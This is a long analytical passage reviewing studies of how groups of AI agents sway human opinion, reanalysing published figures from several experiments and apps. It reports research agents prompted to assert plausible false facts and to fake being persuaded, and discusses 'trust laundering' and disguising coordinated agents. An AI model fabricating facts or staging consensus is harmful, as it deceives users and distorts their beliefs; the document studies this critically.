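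### Feeling outnumbered by programs

Group size had its clearest effect on how much pressure participants felt to agree. Song and colleagues measured this normative influence with two statements, one of which was that the participant had felt obliged to agree with the agents. On a seven-point scale, the average for self-driving cars was 3.13 with one agent and 3.83 with five. For video games, it was 2.92 with one and 3.72 with five. Five agents produced significantly higher scores than one in all four divisions of the data, and three agents did so when they disagreed with the participant. All these averages are below the neutral answer of 4, so even with five agents, participants on average mildly rejected the idea that they had to agree.

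Two of the published figures contain a mistake. The normative-influence averages for agreeing and disagreeing agents are identical to three decimal places, at 2.935 with one agent and 3.750 with five, and so are the standard deviations. Because each participant had one conversation about each topic and one under each stance, the two topic averages must add up to the same total as the two stance averages. For five agents, the topics add up to 7.55 and the stances to 7.50. For one agent, the totals are 6.05 and 5.87. Somebody probably copied one stance's numbers over the other's. If one stance's numbers are right, the other's averages should be 3.11 with one agent and 3.80 with five, a gap of about 0.7 instead of 0.8. Five agents would still exert more normative influence than one, but we can't tell from these figures whether disagreement creates more pressure than agreement.

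Informational influence did not differ between the groups. For this measure, participants responded to statements about whether the agents had influenced their decision and whether they had accepted the agents' opinion because it was persuasive. No statement covered the thought that "five of them can't all be wrong." So although people in larger groups did not report being more persuaded, they may still have treated the number of agents as evidence.

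The participants' answers in their own words are more helpful here. Song and colleagues sorted them into categories and counted:

| Answer (per cent of participants) | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to agree | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Found the arguments convincing when the agents agreed with them | 58 | 55 | 50 |
| Found the arguments convincing when the agents disagreed with them | 32 | 27 | 37 |
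| Changed their opinion at least somewhat when the agents disagreed with them | 18 | 29 | 37 |

People found the arguments about equally convincing whoever presented them, as one would expect from a shared script, while reports of pressure rose. This pattern fits normative influence better than informational influence, but the counts are small. The first row represents one, four and six people, and the difference between one of 31 and six of 30 is borderline significant.

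Those who did feel pressure described it much as people describe pressure from human groups. "It was basically a 3-against-1 situation," one wrote. Another compared the five agents to a "high school clique," and others felt "ganged up on" or cornered. Participants felt excluded almost only when the agents disagreed with them. This minority felt left out by agents they knew to be artificial, although Deutsch and Gerard thought that a machine could hardly exert normative influence.

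At least two people in the three-agent group connected the pressure they felt to the host's announcement that the agents all agreed. One said it had made them "feel like an outsider" for a split second. Another said the host had "made it a point" that the other agents agreed while the participant was the odd one out. A designer could remove the announcement and keep the agents, so it matters whether the announcement or the agents themselves caused the pressure.

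Age also complicates the comparison. Participants averaged 31.9 years old in the five-agent group and over 38 in each of the others. Within the five-agent group, younger people reported more pressure, by about 0.035 points per year of age on self-driving cars. If that slope holds more generally, an age gap of 6.6 years would account for about 0.23 of the 0.70-point difference between five agents and one on this topic. The slope did not appear in the other two groups, so the adjustment is rough. Song and colleagues checked that the groups were similar in their familiarity with the topics, attitudes to AI and tendency to conform, but they did not check age.

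### Is reactance the reason that five did no better than three?

Five agents created the most pressure, but three produced the largest shift. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger group provoked reactance, which made some people hold on to their own opinions. Some comments from people in the five-agent group who moved away from the agents' position fit this explanation. One thought that the agents "all had an agenda", and others felt cornered or ganged up on.

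The age data also give the account a little support. In the three-agent group, younger people shifted more toward the agents' opinion on video games. If that tendency were general, the five-agent group, which was younger, should have shifted further than the others, and the fact that it did not would need an explanation.

But the drop attributed to reactance may not exist. Song and colleagues report no significant difference in opinion shift between three agents and five. With about 30 people in each group, two averages have to differ by around half a point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In Asch's experiments, too, the effect hardly grew after the third opponent, and reactance was not needed to explain that. More participants also said they had changed their opinion after talking to five agents than after talking to three, which is the opposite of a drop.

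Song and colleagues also count the people who moved away from the agents' position. They report 7 people (21 per cent) with three agents and 12 (30 per cent) with five. But the five-agent group had 30 people, so 12 would be 40 per cent, and 30 per cent would be nine people. Either way, the difference from the three-agent group is small enough to be due to chance. Moving away is also not a reliable sign of reactance to a group, because people with one agent moved away slightly on average, and they had no group to resist.

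Song and colleagues did not measure reactance in this experiment, although researchers can do so with a questionnaire. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) did measure it, in an experiment where each person talked to one AI agent. Reactance averaged 2.75 when the agent kept its own stance and 2.09 when it adapted its stance to the user's. A single agent that keeps its stance can therefore provoke reactance, and the remaining question is how much more larger groups provoke. Song and colleagues recommend that future studies measure reactance directly and test groups of two and four agents. Their explanation would gain support if the people who moved away from the agents' opinion were the ones who scored high on reactance, and if such people became more common as the group grew.

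### Five agents and two paintings

The same laboratory also tested larger groups on matters of taste. In *The More, the Stronger?* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), people discussed two paintings with either one or five agents. Their opinions moved significantly further toward the agents' view with five agents than with one.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that five agents are too many. If a group of five provokes resistance, it should have been less persuasive here as well. However, people may well feel less need to defend a judgment about a painting than one about regulating video games, because they have no long-held opinion about a picture they have just seen and lose nothing by changing their minds. The researchers list prior beliefs among the factors that may change the effect, along with how inauthentic the AI comments seem and how closely the agents' preferences match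 the person's own. The experiment had no three-agent version, so it cannot show whether three would have been more persuasive than five.

### When agreement carries information

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested the same three group sizes on questions that have correct answers, unlike those about paintings and the regulation of video games. In the first study, 260 people in Japan predicted from short profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Each participant made 50 predictions on one kind of question. They answered alone, saw the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again.

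The advisers were small statistical models, each right on exactly 70 per cent of the cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each model had learned from a different random selection of the data, so they often disagreed, and when they did agree, that was real evidence that they were right. If their mistakes were fully independent, a majority of three would be right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. The actual majorities were probably less accurate, because the selections all came from the same 500 training cases and the models would share some mistakes.

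People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy on income was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68 per cent with three and 64 per cent with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on either task, although a simple count of five votes should offer a further benefit. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending.

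Participants did not feel more pressure when there were more advisers. Their average ratings of pressure or pushiness, on a scale from 0 to 6, were between 1.1 and 1.6 in every group. This contrasts with the experiment by Song and colleagues, and a likely reason is the difference in format. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers appeared one after another, each with a prediction and a short explanation. They did not chat, praise each other or remark that the participant was alone. If that explanation is right, designers can show several opinions without making people feel pressured. The two experiments also differed in country, subject and how they asked about pressure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

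There were also some signs of informational influence. One participant, who had five advisers, said that when the AI kept presenting a different view, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Tsuchiya and Baba also tested 18 correlations between people's ratings of the advisers and how often they switched to the majority's answer. Three were significant, where chance would produce about one. Two of these linked switching to a belief that the AI was more intelligent than the participant, and the third linked it to felt pressure.

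People may therefore treat agreement among AI agents as evidence when a question has a right answer, and more as social pressure when it does not. Treating it as evidence was sensible in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, because the advisers had partly independent information. It would have been a mistake in the experiment on cars and video games, because the agents were scripted to agree.

### Pressure in a good cause

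Song and colleagues regard their results as an opportunity as well as a danger. Campaigns against smoking and heavy drinking already tell people what most others do or think. They suggest that a health app could create such a norm itself, without new content, by having several agents support the same goal. NUS Computing suggests a virtual support group for someone who wants to quit smoking, and tutors that work together to guide a student. It also warns that the same method could make a fringe political idea look popular, and recommends more variety in opinions, as well as rules for coordinated AI behaviour.

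It is reasonable to use several agents to encourage a smoker who joins a support group, if the smoker knows how they work and can turn them off. The smoker has asked for encouragement and may welcome some pressure to keep a promise, whereas a voter who asks about a referendum has not asked for pressure. The larger groups in the experiment gave no additional arguments, so any extra persuasion came from something other than better reasons. The idea is even weaker for education, since a student who accepts an answer because three tutors repeat it may understand it no better than before. The university's example works best if each tutor explains a different approach, but that is closer to an argumentative design than to a group that shares an opinion.

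It is also unclear whether the change would last. Song and colleagues hope that normative pressure could produce lasting, internalised changes, but their session took about 45 minutes and they did not contact participants again. Agreement that comes from a wish to fit in may fade once the group has gone. That would be a problem for someone who wants to stop smoking, because they need the effect to persist after they close the app.

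*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), a Japanese experiment on healthy eating, tested something close to the health proposal. The 480 participants talked to an agent that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second agent called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. In two versions, Yuu expressed scepticism for two turns and accepted the advice in the third; in one of these, it also had a friendly chat with the participant beforehand. In another version, Yuu chatted but never accepted the advice.

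Sasaki and Inaba conclude that an agent that accepts the advice can improve persuasion. But their significant results mostly compare it with an agent that rejects the advice, and rejection lowered attitude change below what the persuader achieved alone. The published differences imply that when Yuu had chatted with the participant and accepted the advice, attitude change was about 0.27 points greater on a five-point scale than with the persuader alone. When Yuu accepted the advice without having chatted, it was about 0.16 points smaller. Neither difference was statistically significant.

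Participants' acceptance jumped in the turn when Yuu was persuaded. But during the first two turns, while Yuu was raising doubts, it had been lower than among people who talked only to the persuader. Some of the jump may therefore have offset the effect of Yuu's earlier objections. A designer of a health app could get much the same result from one agent, without the risk that a second one puts people off.

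Sasaki and Inaba also cite a 2009 experiment in which adding persuaders made people feel more alienated and persuaded fewer of them. Song and colleagues advise designers not to let users feel ganged up on, whatever the number of agents. They suggest, among other things, having a few agents take the user's side. Lee and Lee later tested groups in which one agent dissents.

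## Three AI agents with a majority, a lone dissenter or spreading dissent

Song and colleagues varied the number of agents, which were always unanimous. Lee and Lee, two design researchers at the Korean university UNIST, instead used three agents and varied how many opposed the user. On factual questions, people's answers moved furthest when all three agents opposed them, although part of that movement was away from the agents' position. On questions of value, the arrangement of agents made almost no difference to how far people moved. Lee and Lee did not report whether the factual answers became more or less accurate, which is the study's biggest gap.

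### Who opposes whom

The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each had two group chats with three GPT-4o agents. One chat was about a value question, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip, and the other was about a true-or-false statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Before each chat and after each of its four rounds, participants rated their opinion on a slider from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and their confidence from 0 to 100.

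The program assigned the agents' positions after seeing the user's first answer. The number of agents opposing the user in each round was:

| Condition | Participants | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous majority | 41 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lone dissenter | 43 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spreading dissent | 43 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every agent that did not oppose the user supported them, so the "dissenter" disagreed with both the user and the two agents on the user's side. In Asch's experiments, the helpful dissenter instead broke up a majority that opposed the student. Lee and Lee had no condition in which two agents opposed the user throughout and one took the user's side, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a single AI ally relieves the pressure. The spreading dissent condition had that arrangement in round three, but only after two rounds in which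 the user was in the majority.

The agents were also prompted to argue differently, appealing to social approval, shared values and damage to one's reputation on value questions, and to evidence on factual ones. Any difference in results between the two kinds of question could therefore come from the subject or from the style of argument. The sorting of topics is also debatable, since "Online meetings are more efficient than offline meetings" counted as a value question even though efficiency can be measured.

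### Three opponents and larger changes

The results are clearest for absolute change, the distance between a person's first answer and a later one in either direction. After four rounds on factual questions, absolute change averaged 39.5 points with a unanimous majority, 28.5 with a lone dissenter and 24.2 with spreading dissent.

Lee and Lee express such gaps as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The average was higher with a unanimous majority than with spreading dissent after every round, and *g* was 0.68 after the first round, 1.06 after the third and 1.04 after the last. It was reliably higher than with a lone dissenter only in the last two rounds, when *g* was 0.67 and 0.75.

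These *g* values are somewhat high because they equal the difference in points divided by 14.7, the variation left after the statistical model accounts for some people moving more than others in general. The usual divisor includes that variation between people and would be about 17.8. Using it would shrink every *g* by about a sixth, so the range would be 0.56 to 0.88 instead of 0.68 to 1.06. The effects would still be substantial.

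It is less clear that the number of opponents caused the difference. Song and colleagues gave groups of every size the same arguments, but in this experiment each agent had to add a new reason. A user with three opponents therefore read roughly three times as many opposing reasons as a user with one, and no supporting ones. A person might change their opinion more after reading twelve reasons than after reading four, even if a single agent presented them all. The experiment had no single-agent version to test this.

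### Yielding and hardening

Absolute change doesn't distinguish moving toward the agents' view from moving away from it. Suppose two people both start at +20 on the koala statement, and three agents tell them koalas are marsupials. One falls to −10 and the other rises to +50. Each has moved 30 points, so the average absolute change is 30, but the average *signed* change, which keeps the direction, is zero.

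The signed changes did not differ reliably between the conditions on either task once Lee and Lee had corrected for the number of comparisons. Combining the two measures shows roughly how much movement went each way. If *A* is the average absolute change and *N* the average net movement toward the opposing side, then

movement toward the opposing side = (*A* + *N*)/2

movement away from it = (*A* − *N*)/2

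Applied to the published averages after round four, this gives:

| Task and condition | Absolute change | Net movement toward opponents | Toward | Away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, unanimous majority | 39.5 | 16.2 | 27.8 | 11.6 |
| Factual, lone dissenter | 28.5 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 7.4 |
| Factual, spreading dissent | 24.2 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| Value, unanimous majority | 15.7 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
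| Value, lone dissenter | 15.4 | −2.2 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Value, spreading dissent | 15.5 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

On factual questions, the unanimous majority produced more yielding than the lone dissenter but also more hardening. The net advantage of three opponents over one was therefore only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The scale probably understates hardening, since a person who starts at +40 has 90 points of room to yield and only 10 to harden.

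Individual changes were just as mixed. When people faced a unanimous majority on factual questions, 10 of 41 gave later answers that were all on the agents' side of their first answer, and seven gave later answers that were all on the opposite side, more extreme than their first. The other 24 did neither consistently. Lee and Lee acknowledge this, describing a group that "moved a lot but showed mixed directions".

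### A gap that opened too early

The lone-dissenter and spreading conditions were identical for the first two rounds, with one agent opposing the user and two agreeing, under the same instructions. Any gap between them in those rounds is therefore due to chance, including which people and which of the six factual statements were in each group.

After round two on factual questions, people with a lone dissenter had moved a net 13.0 points toward the dissenter, while people in the spreading condition had moved 0.3 points away. Their absolute changes were 22.2 and 15.2 points, respectively. By the end, after two more agents had turned against the user in the spreading condition and none had in the other, the gap in absolute change had shrunk to about 4 points. The final figure for spreading dissent is low mostly because that group had changed less before any dissent spread.

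The same accident inflates the published comparison between the majority and spreading dissent in the early rounds. Pooling the 86 people who faced one opponent gives a better estimate. After round one, their average absolute change was 15.1 points, against 20.9 for people who faced three opponents, a gap that chance could explain. After round two, the averages were 18.7 and 29.4, a gap of nearly 11 points that chance is unlikely to produce. So three opponents probably did change people's factual answers more than one did, though by less than the comparison with the spreading group alone suggests.

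Lee and Lee delayed the switches until rounds three and four partly to establish a baseline before dissent spread, but they measured every change from the answer people gave before the chat. From the end of round two, people who then watched two agents change sides moved a further 8.7 points toward the opposing view, compared with 0.8 points for people whose lone dissenter remained alone. That would be a more interesting finding than the published one, but a rough margin of error, calculated from the published model, is 12 points either way, so the difference may be due to chance. An analysis of each person's own change after round two would give a more precise estimate.

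### Value questions

On value questions, absolute change differed very little between the arrangements (*g* between 0.00 and 0.15). Lee and Lee conclude that personal values dominated. Consistent with this, only 9 to 12 per cent of people changed sides by crossing the midpoint at least once, compared with 26 to 46 per cent on factual questions. People have little stake in whether koalas are bears and can change their minds without embarrassment, but a view on tipping is harder to give up after thirty years of tipping waiters.

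But opinions may have moved in different directions across the three conditions, even though they moved equal distances. Only 7 of 41 people facing a unanimous majority stayed more extreme than their first answer throughout the value chat, compared with 18 of 43 in each of the other two conditions, where two agents began on the user's side. A simple test of that difference gives a p-value below .01, but the comparison was unplanned and one of many possible, so it needs replication. Still, the two groups with AI allies behaved alike, and their behavior resembles the entrenchment that Song and colleagues reported, on questionable figures, among people whose agents agreed with them. If a designer adds a lone dissenter to two agents that agree with the user, the two supporters may influence the user more than the dissenter does.

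Participants reported slightly more pressure to misstate their beliefs on factual questions than on value questions. This counts against the idea, suggested by comparing earlier experiments, that people treat agreement among agents as evidence on factual questions and mainly as pressure on value questions.

### Confidence, reversals and what people said about themselves

Average confidence rose in every condition. On factual questions it rose by 22 points with three opponents, 14 with a lone dissenter and 28 with spreading dissent. The last two increases differ significantly (*g* = 0.77). In a workshop paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) suggest that gradual convergence can feel like accumulating evidence. However, nearly 11 points of the final 14-point gap existed after round two, when the two conditions were still identical.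 After that, confidence rose by 10 points with spreading dissent and 7 with a lone dissenter.

In the same workshop paper, Lee and Lee write that the majority raised confidence "quickly and strongly". But the effect sizes they give for this are for absolute changes in confidence, which include falls as well as rises. The actual increase in confidence with a unanimous majority did not differ reliably from that in either of the other two conditions at any point.

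Some of the rise in confidence may have little to do with the agents' positions. Tsuchiya and Baba found that confidence rose after AI advice in most of their groups, whether people had one adviser or five. Lee and Lee also had no comparison group that answered five times without agents. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained less confidence than others.

On the factual question, 19 of the 41 people with a unanimous majority changed sides at least once, compared with 11 of 43 with a lone dissenter and 16 of 43 with spreading dissent. The three rates did not differ significantly (p = .139). These counts include people who crossed the midpoint and came back, so not everyone counted ended up agreeing with their opponents.

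Lee and Lee also asked participants to rate their compliance, meaning that social pressure had led them to give answers they didn't believe, and their conversion, Moscovici's term for a change in private belief. Neither rating differed significantly between the three conditions (p = .31 and .72). Average compliance ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 and average conversion from 4.5 to 4.9, so participants were much more willing to say they had changed their minds than that they had given in to pressure. These reports may be accurate, or participants may have preferred the more flattering explanation. Both ratings were higher among people who were more accepting of AI.

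People rated the agents as considerably more trustworthy with a lone dissenter than with a unanimous majority (4.8 against 3.5 out of 7 on factual questions). Lee and Lee credit this to the dissenter, but they had averaged its rating with those of the two agents who agreed with the user. The dissenter itself scored slightly lower than those two, though the difference was not significant. A simpler reading is that people trust agents who agree with them, and tolerate one that disagrees more easily when the others agree.

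### Yes-men, scripts and sudden converts

Participants' written comments show that their reactions depended heavily on what they thought the agents were. Some who faced a unanimous majority found the agreement reassuring. Others found it repetitive or suspected, more or less correctly, that the agents were following a script. Some people held on to their first answer more firmly when the agents sounded scripted. One participant who faced a unanimous majority wrote that "All AIs aligned with what I already thought", although the program had assigned all three agents to oppose that participant. This person may have changed their mind early and forgotten doing so.

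When two agents supported the user, some people dismissed them as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. This instinct was sensible but wrong, because all three agents ran on the same model and the program had chosen their positions in the same mechanical way.

Participants reacted differently to spreading dissent. One wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Others suspected the agents of jumping on a bandwagon, and one reported agreeing in public without being convinced. The agents' changes of position were scripted, not prompted by an argument. The program replaced one supporter's instructions before round three and the other's before round four. The new instructions told the agent to acknowledge the shift naturally, with a phrase such as "Thinking it through, I now...", and to refer to the dissenter's earlier point, so users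 had no way to tell the scripted change from real persuasion.

### Toward the truth or away from it

Half of the factual statements were true and half were false. The agents took their positions from the user's first answer, so opposing agents defended the truth only if that answer was wrong. A user who correctly rejected the koala statement, for example, met opponents who argued for it. When agents had to oppose a true statement, the prompt told them to present a plausible false fact as true. For instance, Cleopatra lived closer in time to the Moon landing than to the building of the great pyramids, and agents opposing this statement had to assert the opposite.

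This changes how to read a comment that Lee and Lee quote in favour of well-argued dissent: "They quoted exact years and definitions; that convinced me in the factual task." The agents may have invented the years. Lee and Lee cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

Suppose that a share *p* of people begin with the right answer. The agents correct a share *a* of those who are wrong and mislead a share *b* of those who are right. The change in accuracy is

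(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

If the agents are equally persuasive either way, so that *a* = *b*, this becomes *a*(1 − 2*p*), which is negative whenever more than half of the people start out right. If 60 of 100 people are right at first and 30 per cent of each group change sides, 12 become right and 18 become wrong, leaving 54 right. A group that automatically opposes its user therefore makes people less accurate unless it is noticeably better at correcting errors than at creating them. Lee and Lee recorded the data needed to check whether it is, since a final answer is right if it falls on the correct side of the midpoint.

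Tsuchiya and Baba did measure accuracy, and their data include the arrangement missing here, in which two AI advisers contradict the user and a third agrees. They compared this with unanimous contradiction by all three. The figures below are percentages of the cases in which the user's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Prediction task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Same: split two to one | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Same: split two to one |
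|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21 | 60 | 90 | 46 |
| Reoffending | 42 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| Dating | 32 | 65 | 59 | 37 |

One ally made people far more likely to stand by a correct answer, as in Asch's experiments, but also far more likely to stand by a wrong one. Overall accuracy in these cases was slightly lower with a split panel than with a unanimous one on all three tasks, though the difference was significant only for income. People followed a divided panel less, but they did not get better at telling when it was wrong. With five advisers, a four-to-one split still improved people's predictions, but a three-to-two split did not reliably improve them.

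### Does a dissenter make people think?

In a summary for their university department, Lee and Lee write that a persistent minority "sometimes led to slower, more profound shifts in attitudes". In the workshop paper, they add that it changed opinions the least and promoted more deliberate engagement. But after every round, opinions on factual questions had changed least with spreading dissent.

The timing of the lone dissenter's influence doesn't fit a slow process either. On factual questions, people moved a net 13.7 points toward the dissenter, 11.8 of them in the first round. With three opponents, net movement grew from 9.8 points after the first round to 16.2 by the end. If these patterns are real, the majority influenced people more gradually than the dissenter did.

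Lee and Lee also point out that more people moved consistently toward a lone dissenter (14 of 43) than toward a unanimous majority (10 of 41), but chance could easily explain the difference. Conversion in Moscovici's sense should outlast the conversation, or appear when people answer privately after resisting in public. A half-hour session that collects only one kind of answer can detect neither, and Lee and Lee concede in the full paper that they cannot confirm lasting change.

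The best evidence for reflection comes from participants' comments. One wrote that the dissenting agent "forced me to reconsider my reasoning", and another reported checking facts before changing position, though people saw vague or repetitive dissent as stubbornness. The comments make it plausible that some users reflected, but nobody measured how common this was or whether it was rarer when all three agents opposed the user. The system stored timestamps, so a first check would be whether people took longer to answer when one agent disagreed. A better check would be to ask them afterwards to explain why the statement is true or false, and score the explanations.

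### Showing where agreement comes from

In the workshop paper, Lee and Lee make three proposals, which they call "design provocations". They tested none of them.

One option is to show users whether the agents share tools, memory or sources, and to point out when several agents rely on the same evidence. People seem to need this help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car once from photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others saw all three. The researchers picked the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the other two agreed, so their agreement did not indicate accuracy.

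People still treated agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was right. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut the rate at which they overruled wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Accuracy on the agreeing cases rose by 3.8 points because the AI was right three times out of four. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58 per cent of the time, showing the assessments would have made them less accurate.

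Mishra and colleagues did not test the proposed label stating that both assessments came from one model. But they cite a 2019 study by Yousif and colleagues in which people treated sources that depended on each other as independent confirmation, even after being told that only independent support should count. An honest label in the UNIST experiment would have had to disclose more than shared sources, because the most important fact about those agents was that a program had ordered them to disagree with the user.

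In the full paper, however, Lee and Lee also recommend that agents who agree give varied reasons, for instance one citing figures and another a case, so that their agreement looks less coordinated. Varied reasons are useful if each is sound, but making three agents on one model seem different could lead users to trust their consensus more without making it any more trustworthy.

The workshop paper's second proposal is a rule that agents may change position only if they have outside evidence, not merely because other agents have changed theirs. This would have ruled out the switches in the spreading condition. The rule addresses a danger that Lee and Lee call "trust laundering", in which one agent introduces a false source and others repeat it until it seems well supported. But it only works if something checks the evidence, because an invented date about Cleopatra also looks like outside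 evidence. In the full paper, Lee and Lee also suggest logs that record why agents converged or changed sides, which would at least let users trace a claim back to the agent that introduced it.

The remaining proposal is to slow users down when agents converge quickly or confidence climbs, by asking for a justification, adding a moment for reflection or delaying the news that the agents agree. Lee and Lee want designers to reserve the heavier versions for high-stakes decisions, because being slowed down is tiring. Research on single AI advisers, summarised by Mishra and colleagues, offers some support for the proposal. Making people think before they accept advice reduces overreliance but requires more effort. A pause alone may not be enough. Participants in the UNIST experiment already had to stop after every round and set two sliders before continuing, and those facing three opponents still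 moved an average of 39 points on questions of fact.

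## Groups of AI voices outside the laboratory

In the experiments on group pressure, researchers decided how many agents took part and which side each one defended. In ordinary use, the user, a company or someone the user has never heard of may make that choice. People who open the app Social.AI choose their own crowd of artificial followers. Readers of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView argued with AI accounts for months without knowing it. Studies of such cases rarely have a comparison group, so they provide better evidence of what people experience than of whether their opinions changed.

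### A social network with one human user

Social.AI looks like the social network X, but every account except the user's is an AI agent. Michael Sayman, who had worked at Meta and Google, released it for the iPhone in 2024. According to the technology site Xataka On, new users could choose among 32 types of follower, including fans, trolls and intellectuals. When the user writes a post, dozens of agents reply almost at once, and answering one of them brings further replies. The agents don't talk to each other and there is no feed to browse, so little happens unless the user posts.

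Users know that the followers are artificial. In its App Store listing for *SocialAI*, Friendly Apps says that the app "does not have real users" and promises "the boost of always being surrounded by your AI community". Sayman described the app to Texan News as a private space where people can "think through their life decisions".

Yu, Wu and Lan (2026), in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, studied both what the public wrote about the app and what it was like to use. They first collected 883 comments from social media, app reviews and news sites. Some commenters hoped to hear the pros and cons of a choice before making it. Brief praise outnumbered brief dislike by 96 comments to 67, but the largest category, with 238 comments, was about risks, such as bots crowding people off the internet. These counts are a poor guide to public opinion, because many commenters had evidently never opened the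 app and the five categories add up to only 625, so at least 258 comments fit none of them.

For the second part, 20 people recruited through an American university used Social.AI every day for a week and kept a diary, in return for a $10 gift card. None had been a regular user before. Yu and colleagues sorted the diary passages by theme:

| Theme | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Feeling supported | 24 |
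| Useful or thought-provoking answers | 20 |
| Feeling popular | 17 |
| Different perspectives | 14 |
| Repetitive, uniform replies | 80 |
| Shallow emotional connection | 41 |
| Tiredness from too many replies | 13 |
| Social pressure | 7 |
| Guilt about the agents | 7 |

The study had only 20 participants, so the 80 mentions of sameness must be passages, not people, and a few annoyed diarists may have written many of them. Still, there were only 14 mentions of different perspectives, which is striking in an app that lets users pick their critics. One participant chose new follower types in the hope of "something to be different" and got similar replies. Another complained that the agents "only agree with me" and that he no longer felt like talking to them. A PC Gamer reviewer likewise wrote that "even critics and cynics are yes men".

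A person who posts a political opinion on Social.AI may meet a crowd that agrees with it. Song and colleagues reported that five agreeing agents made people's opinions more extreme, though their figures are questionable. Nobody knows whether Social.AI has this effect, because Yu and colleagues did not measure opinions. Their participants noticed the flattery and tired of it, which may have protected them from becoming more extreme, but people who enjoy agreement might notice the flattery less and keep using the app.

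The pressure in the diaries also differed from that in the laboratory, as it was mostly to keep posting rather than to agree. Agents kept asking one woman whether she had found inspiration or tried their suggestions. She knew that they were AI but still felt she had to come up with "something worth posting about".

Yu and colleagues describe a decline from early delight to fatigue. But novelty wears off with most apps, especially when a researcher sends a reminder every morning, and the published counts do not show how the themes changed from day to day. The study also had no comparison group using a single chatbot. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one chatbots also leave people feeling poorly understood, so that complaint is weak evidence about groups. A single chatbot can't cause the problem of near-identical replies from dozens of accounts, so even without a control group the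 diaries establish that this problem occurs, though not how common it is among the app's ordinary users.

### Putting one question to many models

Other services let users compare real differences between models. In AI Roundtable, from the Swedish company Opper, the user writes a question, defines the possible answers and chooses from over 200 models. Wunderlich explains in *About the AI Roundtable* that in a poll each model votes and gives its reasons without being told that others are taking part. In a debate, models that disagree then see each other's names, votes and arguments and may change their answers, and another model summarises the discussion. CIOL reports that Perplexity's Model Council also sends a single query to several models. Users of both services know that every voice is artificial.

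Wunderlich, who helped build Roundtable, writes that agreement among five leading models is "a stronger signal than any single answer". Whether that is true depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what a vote means in the ideal case. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each adviser is independently right with probability *p*. If the majority leads by *d* votes, the chance that it is right is

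*p*<sup>*d*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*d*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup>)

The strength of a vote as evidence depends only on how many more advisers choose one answer than the other, so a 3–2 vote is exactly as strong as one AI adviser's answer. Disagreement is normal even among good advisers. With 20 advisers that are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61 per cent of cases. A user who takes every split as a sign that the advisers are unreliable on that question would often be wrong.

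Shared mistakes change the picture. In the following illustration, five models are each right 70 per cent of the time. In the last column, they keep that average, but on 5 per cent of questions a common misconception makes all five wrong together:

| Vote | Chance the majority is right, independent mistakes | Same, with a common misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98.6% | 80% |
| 4–1 | 92.7% | 96% |
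| 3–2 | 70% | 74% |

In the last column, a 4–1 vote is more reassuring than a unanimous one, because a single dissenter shows that the shared misconception is absent. Real mistakes are less regular than this, but a user still can't tell from a unanimous vote alone whether all five models are right or all five are wrong.

Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. On questions of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3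 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote count could not be used to identify which model was right.

Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce the errors they share. If two models each accept a share *e* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept a share *e*² + *re*(1 − *e*) of those claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs of models by reading their verdicts from their internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept a quarter of false claims, that would reduce shared errors only from 13 to 11 per cent. Two more accurate models from one family, each accepting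 a fifth of false claims, would share errors on just under 10 per cent, with *r* still at 0.36. In the study's data, the benefit of mixing families was about one percentage point with one method and absent with another.

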